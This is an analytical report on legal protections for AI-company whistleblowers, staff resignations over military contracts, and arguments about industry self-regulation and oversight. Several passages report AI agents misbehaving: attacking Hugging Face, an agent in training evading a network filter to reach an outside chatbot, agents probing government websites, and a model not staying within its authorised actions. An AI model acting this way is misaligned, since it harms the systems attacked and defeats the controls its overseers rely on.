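The policies against retaliation that Morgan Dwyer cited to the New York City Council are OpenAI's own promise to its staff. American law offers firmer protection, but mostly to people who take a concern to an official or a manager. It offers much less to someone who posts the same concern on X, as Jacob Coxon did.

These laws are also poorly suited to people who resign. They mainly stop employers from dismissing or demoting staff for speaking out, but someone who resigns has already given up the job and may still lose shares or face a lawsuit over confidential information.

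### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples. Of the two, only OpenAI had the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" frontier developer with extra duties. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and newer models have probably added companies to the list.

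California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It covers every employee, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law or regulation (FindLaw). SB 53 expanded what employees can report by creating new rules for AI developers. Large developers must now publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager that the company has broken one of these rules.

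Employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law have weaker protection. SB 53 protects them only if they are "covered employees", defined as staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (FindLaw). LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to a handful of specialists or extend it to everyone in information security. The definition leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

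The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. To qualify, an employee who foresaw something like the July attack on Hugging Face would have needed reason to expect harm on that scale. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and so excludes most of what people who resigned over Pentagon contracts objected to.

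A covered employee may report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and to share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. The company may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but the section doesn't require this. This partly addresses a problem at OpenAI in 2024, when a complaint about Sam Altman might have gone to a safety committee he sat on. But LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote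 an anonymous report, especially if it lets only a few people use the channel.

The remedies are stronger than the definitions. An employee who sues must show that retaliation probably played a part in the employer's action. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. However, the penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

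Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The bill's history supports this. An early draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have opened the anonymous channel to any employee who believed in good faith that the company's activities posed a critical risk, but the enacted section offers it only to covered employees. Legislators also lowered the draft's threshold of more than 100 people, so they made it easier for a danger to qualify while reducing the number of people who could safely report one. "Illusion" is too harsh for the law as a whole, because any employee can report a breach of it, but it reasonably describes what the law offers a worried engineer outside the safety team.

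### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover employees and independent contractors, expressly including former ones, whereas SB 53 refers only to employees.

People could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This standard sets no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

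The bill would also cover security lapses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. William Saunders made almost exactly that claim about OpenAI when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2024. The U.S. Senate's text would explicitly protect a later witness like him, because it covers disclosures to any member or committee of Congress, as well as to regulators, law enforcement and managers. It does not list newspapers or the public as recipients.

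Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Someone who won would get their job back, double back pay and compensation, including legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first. The ban on retaliation extends to conditions "of employment or post-employment", which might stop a company from punishing former employees by shutting them out of share sales, as OpenAI threatened to do before May 2024. People who resign would benefit more from this protection than from reinstatement.

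Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating over what to add to the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the protections do not pass before the new Congress begins in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which need not hurt the bill's chances because half its original sponsors were Democrats.

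Another federal proposal could weaken California's existing protections for staff. Representative Lori Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the House AI package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Employees could lose protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 if Congress replaced its duties without adding equivalent protection. By November Trahan was reworking the main safety bill to override only less strict state laws, which would reduce that risk.

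### New York, Illinois, Europe and Britain

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to contain no whistleblower section like California's. Staff in New York have less need of one, because the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered such dangers since January 2025, so employees there do not depend entirely on SB 315, the state's frontier AI law.

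In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former employees and contractors, and companies cannot make them sign away its protections. Unlike SB 53, it sometimes protects people who go public. They usually have to report to the authorities first and wait for a response, but they can go straight to the public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

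The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An employee in Dublin could therefore be protected for reporting that Google had broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models when it developed Gemini, but could not use the Act to complain about how the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network.

British law matters most for Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, among other things. They must also reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger need not be illegal or in Britain. Workers can report to their employer or to designated outside bodies, and in narrower circumstances to the press. Any contract term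 that prevents a protected disclosure is void, so the lifelong ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori described could not lawfully prevent every safety warning. It might still stop her from giving an opinion about the company.

### Four employees under these rules

The table shows how four employees would probably fare if each took a concern to a suitable authority instead of the press. Judges have decided few, if any, cases about AI staff, so several of the entries are predictions.

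| What the employee reports | California | Proposed federal Act | EU, under the AI Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety failure the company concealed | Protected if it breaches SB 53 or another law | Probably protected | Protected if it breaches the AI Act | Probably protected |
| A lawful military contract | Not protected | Only if the employer ignored a specific danger | Not protected | Only if it endangers someone's health or safety |
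| Details of a classified deployment | Only a breach of law, through a lawful route | Only if the disclosure is lawful | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively military | Not if the disclosure is a crime |
| A forecast of disaster, with no breach | Only a specific catastrophic danger, reported by covered staff | Only if the employer ignored a specific danger | Not protected | Only if the harm is likely |

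Employees who report a concealed safety failure have the strongest protection everywhere. Microsoft, for example, skipped a safety review before its GPT-4 test in India. If a large developer now skipped a review that its published framework required, any of its employees in California could report the breach with legal protection.

Jan Leike's complaint about missing computing power is harder to classify. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements, but a company can make a promise sincerely and later break it. Leike would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had kept publishing the 20% figure after its managers knew they would not provide it.

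An employee who objects to a lawful military contract has almost no legal protection in California. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity, and the general law protects people who refuse to take part in illegal work, but not engineers who refuse lawful work on moral grounds. DeepMind's would-be union and Alex Turner both wanted Google to grant a right to refuse work on those grounds.

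The federal bill and British law offer more protection to employees who can present their objection as a safety problem. If Andreas Kirsch had test results showing that Gemini misidentified civilians, he could argue in Britain that this put people's safety at risk, even if those people lived abroad. Liguori's statement that she was ashamed to work at Google would not qualify, because it is a moral judgement that does not disclose any danger.

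An older American law might also help. It protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it is unclear whether the law covers people working under the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon reportedly used for its AI deals.

Legal protection for an employee who describes a classified deployment depends more on whom they tell than on what they describe. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", and giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime. Someone with a clearance might lawfully tell an inspector general or a congressional committee that a model was selecting targets without proper supervision, but the public might never hear about it. The public is more likely to hear from people without clearances, such as Turner and Kirsch,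 who could only infer what Google could see on the Pentagon's networks.

Coxon predicted disaster without alleging a breach. He worked on pretraining, so he may not have been a covered employee under SB 53. His prediction that AI could kill everyone exceeds the threshold of 50 people, but it did not identify a particular model or failure, so the danger is hard to call specific. A report that his employer was about to train a particular model without a working way to shut it down would be much more likely to qualify.

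In Britain, legal protection for staff who warn of a risk might depend on how probable the risk is. In *Kraus v Penna*, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" to mean more probable than not. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is, on its face, too low to meet that test. Coxon's forecast that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI would meet it if a tribunal thought his belief reasonable. Staff who make more alarming forecasts could therefore get more protection than those who make cautious ones.

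People who object to lawful contracts or make general forecasts can therefore generally expect little protection. Exceptions depend on whether they can describe a concrete danger, and many of the published letters do not describe one. If Congress passed the federal bill, employees would have a reason to describe such dangers in detail to officials, but the public could still receive a vaguer account.

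### The companies' own channels

A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a published policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the executive responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promised a route for taking such reports to its board, and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's general assurance about its own channels who reads the reports or whether they reach the board.

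Anthropic's promise about public criticism would help someone writing a resignation letter more than any hotline would. But the promise concerns safety, so it might not protect an employee who objected to a customer or an advertising plan.

SB 53 does not require companies to publish how many reports they receive or what they do about them. Outsiders learn about the process mainly when it appears to fail. Sayidali and colleagues describe the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

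The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation. A court could compare how OpenAI handled similar accusations against people who had raised no objections, and could examine when managers first discussed dismissing her. SB 53's strict burden of proof might not help her, because harm to children from a chatbot, though serious, meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk only if it occurs in one of the listed ways and on the required scale. Her best argument would probably be that she had reported a breach of another law.

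### What legislators took from the resignations

The federal bill has the clearest documented connection to earlier departures. After former employees exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the agreements did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower rewards. Grassley's office obtained the letter, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

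Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements that year, and his office cited the letter as background when he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. The office of his co-sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, argued in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter current and former employees from telling the federal government, including Congress, about problems. Grassley's office repeated the argument in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, when 22 groups endorsed the bill.

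Two provisions directly address that complaint. The bill would cover former employees, and it would prevent companies from using contracts to take away its protections. The sponsors' statements are about the bill as a whole, so they don't prove that OpenAI's agreements inspired either provision. Still, the sponsors named a practice that people leaving OpenAI had exposed and that the bill would restrict. No other resignation since 2018 has such a well-documented connection to proposed legislation.

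The bill's sponsors were responding more to agreements that restricted what staff could say than to anyone's reasons for leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle AGI. The bill would make it safer for employees to tell Congress what their company is doing, but it would not change how any company handles AGI.

The evidence from California is less direct. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee justified SB 53's protections by arguing that, because the models are so opaque and regulators oversee them so little, it was important to protect experts who "come forward to warn" of risks. That reasoning closely matches the "Right to Warn" letter, but legislators could have reached the same view by reading about whistleblowers in any technical industry.

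Coxon's influence on legislation looks weaker than the headlines suggested, because reporters made the connection themselves in the two articles cited here. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm had grown after his resignation, as senators discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also mentioned his posts when describing the pressure on Congress.

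The dates are also evidence against giving Coxon much credit for the bills. House members introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act announced it the day after he posted, but they cited the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon may have made these bills more urgent. Showing that he changed one would require a draft from before 8 September, a later draft with a new provision, and a legislator's statement that his resignation was the reason for it.

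## The argument over self-regulation

Alex Turner spent months trying to restrain Google by persuading the right people inside the company, and he now thinks this cannot work. "Society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm," he wrote after resigning. Many colleagues who shared his worries have stayed. The Pentagon holds that its suppliers should not restrict lawful military work at all, while Google says it already reviews its contracts properly. These parties disagree partly about values and partly about how much anyone can infer from a few resignations.

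### Binding rules instead of promises

Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that managers cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. His argument holds even if Google's executives are honest, because it assumes only that companies break promises when keeping them becomes expensive, and that the people who might object tend to keep quiet. Besides Jeff Dean, his examples of such silence include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed an international call for red lines that mentioned lethal autonomous weapons. By Turner's account, neither spoke up publicly when the US government was punishing Anthropic for defending such a line.

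Google employees had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes two anonymous employees who circulated the letter against Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. They wrote that staff organising against one dubious project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

Anthropic is a counterexample to Turner's claim about people, because its executives stood firm over two limits in February 2026. But this hardly restrained the Pentagon, which had agreements with eight other companies by 1 May. Turner may be too pessimistic about individuals and still be right that their firmness is not enough, since one company's limit does little if the customer can buy a similar model elsewhere without it.

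His remedies are harder to defend than his diagnosis. A contract can limit a customer only if the customer agrees, and the Pentagon would not. A contract can also restrict the company instead of the customer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares the protests over Project Maven with those over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. It finds that the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, which made staff protests ineffective however many people joined them.

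That comparison comes from a study by Pi and colleagues of 43 disputes over AI systems. They searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "petition" and "lawsuit", added cases from academic work and the news, and kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The team chose well-documented and varied cases, so the study doesn't show how often protests succeed. It is more useful for understanding what happens after an apparent victory. Pi and colleagues found that such victories were often partial or reversible, and that strong coalitions could not make up for a lack of enforceable rules.

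Enforceable rules did not guarantee success either. In Idaho, people who received disability care through Medicaid challenged the state's formula for setting their budgets, and in 2017 a court ordered the state to replace it. Fourteen years after the dispute began, the state still had not fully implemented the replacement. A statute governing the use of AI on classified networks would probably also face a long fight over compliance.

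The resignations support Turner's claim that voluntary limits are fragile. But they are weak evidence that his alternatives would hold, especially since he wants the government to write rules that would restrain it as a customer.

### Staying to exert influence

*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a piece of careers advice, argues that some jobs reduce catastrophic risk even at a company that is making matters worse overall. Making models harder to steal, for example, is useful whatever agreements the company's executives sign. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* adds that insiders can influence releases, research priorities and the allocation of computing power, and can tell governments or the public what they know if necessary. Demis Hassabis, an executive at Google, has made a similar argument for keeping his say in the company's decisions.

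AI workers can have considerable bargaining power. Brookings' *Researchers united* quotes a technologist who once guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites research by Haydn Belfield, who attributed the success of some AI activism to this scarcity and to the workers' coherent culture. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse and got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive, but nobody has organised a threat on that scale to limit what a company may sell.

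If employees can influence a company's decisions from inside, each resignation over principle weakens that influence by leaving one fewer person to object to the next decision. Andreas Kirsch criticised Google's agreement for months as an employee. He can still criticise it, probably more freely, but not in DeepMind meetings.

Turner answers "What steering?" to colleagues who say they are staying to steer the company. He thinks the Pentagon deal may have been the clearest red line that Google's Gemini project will ever face, and he asks when staff would win a binding term if they could not win one there. He also argues that people who stay after a company crosses their red line teach everyone who negotiates with them that they will not act, which makes their next commitment less credible. In his view, the honest options for those who signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons are to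 explain how staying is consistent with it, say why they no longer hold to it, or quit.

This is a good answer to executives who say they stay because they can influence contracts. It is much less persuasive against a researcher who works on preventing models from breaking out of tests, because that person may prevent a serious accident without having any influence over what Google sells to the Pentagon.

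A contributor to *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suggested that people overestimate how much they change others and underestimate how much money, power and prestige change them. This should worry anyone who stays at a frontier developer to do good there. It should also worry those who leave, since they can just as easily overestimate what a public letter will achieve.

Staying is more useful where the company makes it safe to object. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The interviewers were campaigning for better policies and may have heard more from dissatisfied people. But *Evaluating AI Providers'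 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the companies' own documents, gave one developer only 25% for its speak-up culture. That developer's framework mentioned a policy on raising concerns but did not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation.

Resignations cannot settle whether employees can influence a company by staying, because they come disproportionately from people who tried and failed. An employee who talked managers out of a bad contract would have less reason to quit and usually no permission to tell anyone. Google withdrew from a drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, but the public knows about the review only because Bloomberg saw internal records, and the number of similar cases is unknown.

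### Leaving it to elected governments

A serious argument about democracy supports the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Voters elect a government, legislators and courts limit what it may do, and the armed forces act within those limits. A company that forbids a lawful operation gains a say in decisions about war that voters never gave it. People who cheered when Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance might object if another supplier refused to help defend an ally because its owner disliked that country. Staff have even less of a mandate than executives, and some of those who objected to the Pentagon's plans work in London.

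Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, also appealed to urgency, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era," IBTimes UK reported. Commanders would understandably dislike having to consult a supplier's lawyers. Even Dario Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies.

Part of the reply is that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. The Pentagon remained free to buy from companies that accepted its terms, and it did. The democratic argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off a model in the middle of an operation, and much weaker against a limit that both sides accept before delivery.

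"Elected government" also includes Congress, which did not vote on the "any lawful use" terms. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth imposed them through an instruction to his own officials. Someone who thinks elected representatives should decide how the military uses AI has good reason to want Congress to decide, and less reason to accept the department's preferences in the meantime.

Surveillance law is also out of date. Until recently, American agencies had too few analysts to make full use of the location and browsing records they buy. A capable model could use those records to assemble a profile of almost anyone in them. Legislators never imagined this, so their failure to forbid it does not mean they approved it.

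The public may not know what the law allows, because the government sometimes interprets it in secret. From 2006, a US surveillance court accepted that the National Security Agency could collect the phone records of most Americans under a statute covering records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the collection. For most of a decade, a contract that limited an AI model to lawful use would have let the agency run it on those records, and the supplier could not have known this from reading the statute.

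The resignations do little to weaken the democratic argument, since a policy can be legitimate even if some engineers refuse to work on it. Kirsch's complaint that current models are not robust enough for warfare is more awkward for the Pentagon, because it is a warning about a product from someone who helped develop such systems. Anthropic gave the same reason for its limit on autonomous weapons. Elected officials are entitled to decide, but they still need to hear from suppliers that doubt their own product. A contract that gives the supplier no say makes such warnings easier to ignore.

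### How representative are the people who leave?

Around 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees (about 0.3%) signed the April letter against classified work, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Only four people publicly linked their departures to the company's military work. A defender of Google can say that every large organisation has employees who dislike its decisions, and that a review process hasn't failed because it overrules some of them, since having to satisfy everyone would give each employee a veto.

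Google has come closest to making this argument itself. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", as quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Another told Business Insider that Google had been receptive to Turner's ideas.

The argument is right that a few departures from a company of Google's size reveal almost nothing about whether its reviews work, but that does not mean the people who left hold unusual views. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 225 of the 306 people asked about lethal autonomous weapons opposed others working on them. Opposition was much lower for military surveillance, at 115 of 289, and for logistics, at 40 of 281.

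Of the survey respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such a project if their organisation decided to take it on, 61% would sign a petition, 40% would join a public protest and only 1% would do nothing. If Google's staff behaved like this, the April letter would have had far more than 600 signatures.

The gap has several possible explanations. Most Google employees are not machine-learning researchers, the letter concerned all classified work, and saying in a survey that you would protest carries no risk. Some may also have changed their minds since the survey, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine. Fear could also explain part of it. AIWI, a group that studies how AI staff raise concerns, is running an anonymous survey at six developers and plans to publish a report, which may give outsiders a better idea of the views of employees who stay.

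The defence of Google's process also depends on whether the company considered objections before rejecting them. If it did, the process worked, at least in a minimal sense. Turner complains that policy staff never gave him an assessment of his proposal before Google signed. Google's statement that it was receptive doesn't contradict this, because junior staff can like an idea that nobody with authority considers. The company could answer him by showing that someone senior evaluated the proposal before the signing and decided against it.

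In a message to colleagues quoted by Antena 3, Turner also asked how he could trust careful oversight that he could not see if he could not trust Hassabis's easily checked claim that Google's principles had not changed. This explains why a general assurance from Google persuades so few of its critics, though it does not prove that the oversight was poor.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

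The best evidence against self-regulation comes from Anthropic, which tried unusually hard to practise it. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

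Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, particularly for biological weapons. Governments had done less about safety than it had hoped. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

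The original promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy broadened it to let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely.

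They were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. A company that must pause when it declares a model dangerous has an incentive not to declare it, and they preferred candour to a promise Anthropic was not going to keep. Anthropic also retained its existing safeguards. It must now publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining why it decided to proceed. But for the most part Anthropic is still, as they put it, "grading its own homework", because the goals are not binding and an outside party reviews the reports only in narrow circumstances.

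Their preference for candour is reasonable, but it means conceding a good deal to Turner. Anthropic broke its promise openly, without a threat from a customer, and explained in writing that it could not sustain such a promise while its competitors made none, so outsiders can learn this without having to trust a disappointed former employee. If the trouble is competition, a rule that applies to every developer would solve it, which is why Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have lobbied harder for one.

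Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the levels where the most demanding safeguards would have applied, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July. Some of these revisions may have been improvements, but each time Anthropic was rewriting rules that bound it.

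### OpenAI stops its own training

The best evidence for self-regulation comes from OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest unreleased models. Axios reported OpenAI's announcement of the pause on 18 August. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

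OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in a training run evaded a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company ended that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

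A company that cared only about getting ahead would not have delayed its flagship model, because a delay gives competitors time to catch up. No regulator is known to have ordered OpenAI to do it. These decisions are more impressive than a published principle because OpenAI risked its lead by making them.

OpenAI's restraints came after the damage, however. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI restrained itself only once incidents had occurred, despite earlier warnings. This also complicates the case for staying at a company rather than resigning, since the people who gave the warnings had stayed and were apparently ignored.

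Stopping may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. Basu also writes that while Altman was delaying OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI evidently did not expect caution to put those investors off. Outsiders also can't easily check a training pause, because they can see that a company has not released a model but have to take its word that a training run has stopped.

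### Technical danger and powerful customers

OpenAI held back a model that went beyond its instructions, yet seven months earlier it had rushed to announce an agreement with the Pentagon. This suggests that companies restrain themselves more readily over technical danger than over the demands of a powerful customer. This is to be expected, because a model that attacks other companies is a poor product, engineers can demonstrate a technical failure in a test, and executives can fix it without offending anyone important.

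Anthropic did the reverse when, within one week, the same executives loosened a commitment about technical danger and kept another against the wishes of a powerful customer. The company withdrew its promise to pause on the day Amodei met Hegseth, and two days later Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. Google may also have turned down military work on ethical grounds when it withdrew from the drone-swarm contest.

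Whether the company will have to answer for the harm seems to matter more. Pi and colleagues found that people who challenged AI systems tended to obtain a remedy when the harm was well documented and they could trace it to a particular institution. The researchers also found that institutions weighed what they would lose by giving way against what they would lose by resisting. Everyone knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the company could expect more trouble if it happened again. If the Pentagon misuses a model on a classified network, the public and even the supplier may never hear about it. But a company that refuses the Pentagon can lose its government business immediately.

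This explanation fits OpenAI and Google better than it fits Anthropic, which accepted a large and certain loss to prevent harms that people might never have traced to it. Its executives may have believed what they said, or they may have expected customers and staff to reward them for it. Three companies and a handful of decisions are too few to establish a general law. But relying on self-regulation for military contracts means relying on it where companies have the least to fear from getting it wrong.

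### What outside checks would have reached

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the same four layers. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

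The government does not appoint the auditors or specify how they should test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 give some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

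A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence, so a company that scored zero might have excellent security and sensibly say nothing about it. But Wang and colleagues identified this lack of evidence as the flaw in the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises or tell the public whether companies were keeping them. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had also signed the earlier commitments. The accord's new requirement for an outside auditor is an improvement if the auditor's findings reach someone outside the company. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) require reports to the board but not to the public.

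The accord would not have affected the contracts that people resigned over. Kalinowski, Turner and Liguori were worried about how the customer intended to use the technology, whereas the signatories promised to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" and does not hack systems "in unintended ways". If a Pentagon analyst asked Gemini to search purchased location data for people who had attended a protest, and it did so accurately, it would be behaving as intended.

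Independent auditors with a wider brief could do more. They could test before delivery whether a model is reliable enough for military work, which would address Kirsch's doubts about robustness. Checking how the Pentagon then uses the model would be much harder. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google Cloud said in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini at secret and top-secret levels, and that the Defense Department had authorised its equipment for secret work, including an appliance with no outside connection. An auditor would need security clearances and the Pentagon's permission to see the records of such a system.

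Auditors could much more easily examine how a company reached its decision. They could report whether a review took place before executives signed, who took part, and whether anyone answered the objections. Such an audit would have tested Kalinowski's claim that OpenAI did not deliberate enough and René Mayrhofer's claim that Google's management decided without internal debate. It would not require anyone to reveal a military secret, but the accord does not oblige companies to allow one.

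Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators should notice dangerous models early, and they might also notice a company training a special version of a model that seldom refuses requests. But they could still miss a military agreement, because Turner had an employee's access and learned of Google's Pentagon agreement only from a group chat. Evaluators would need to read government contracts before the company signs them, and neither company is known to have promised that.

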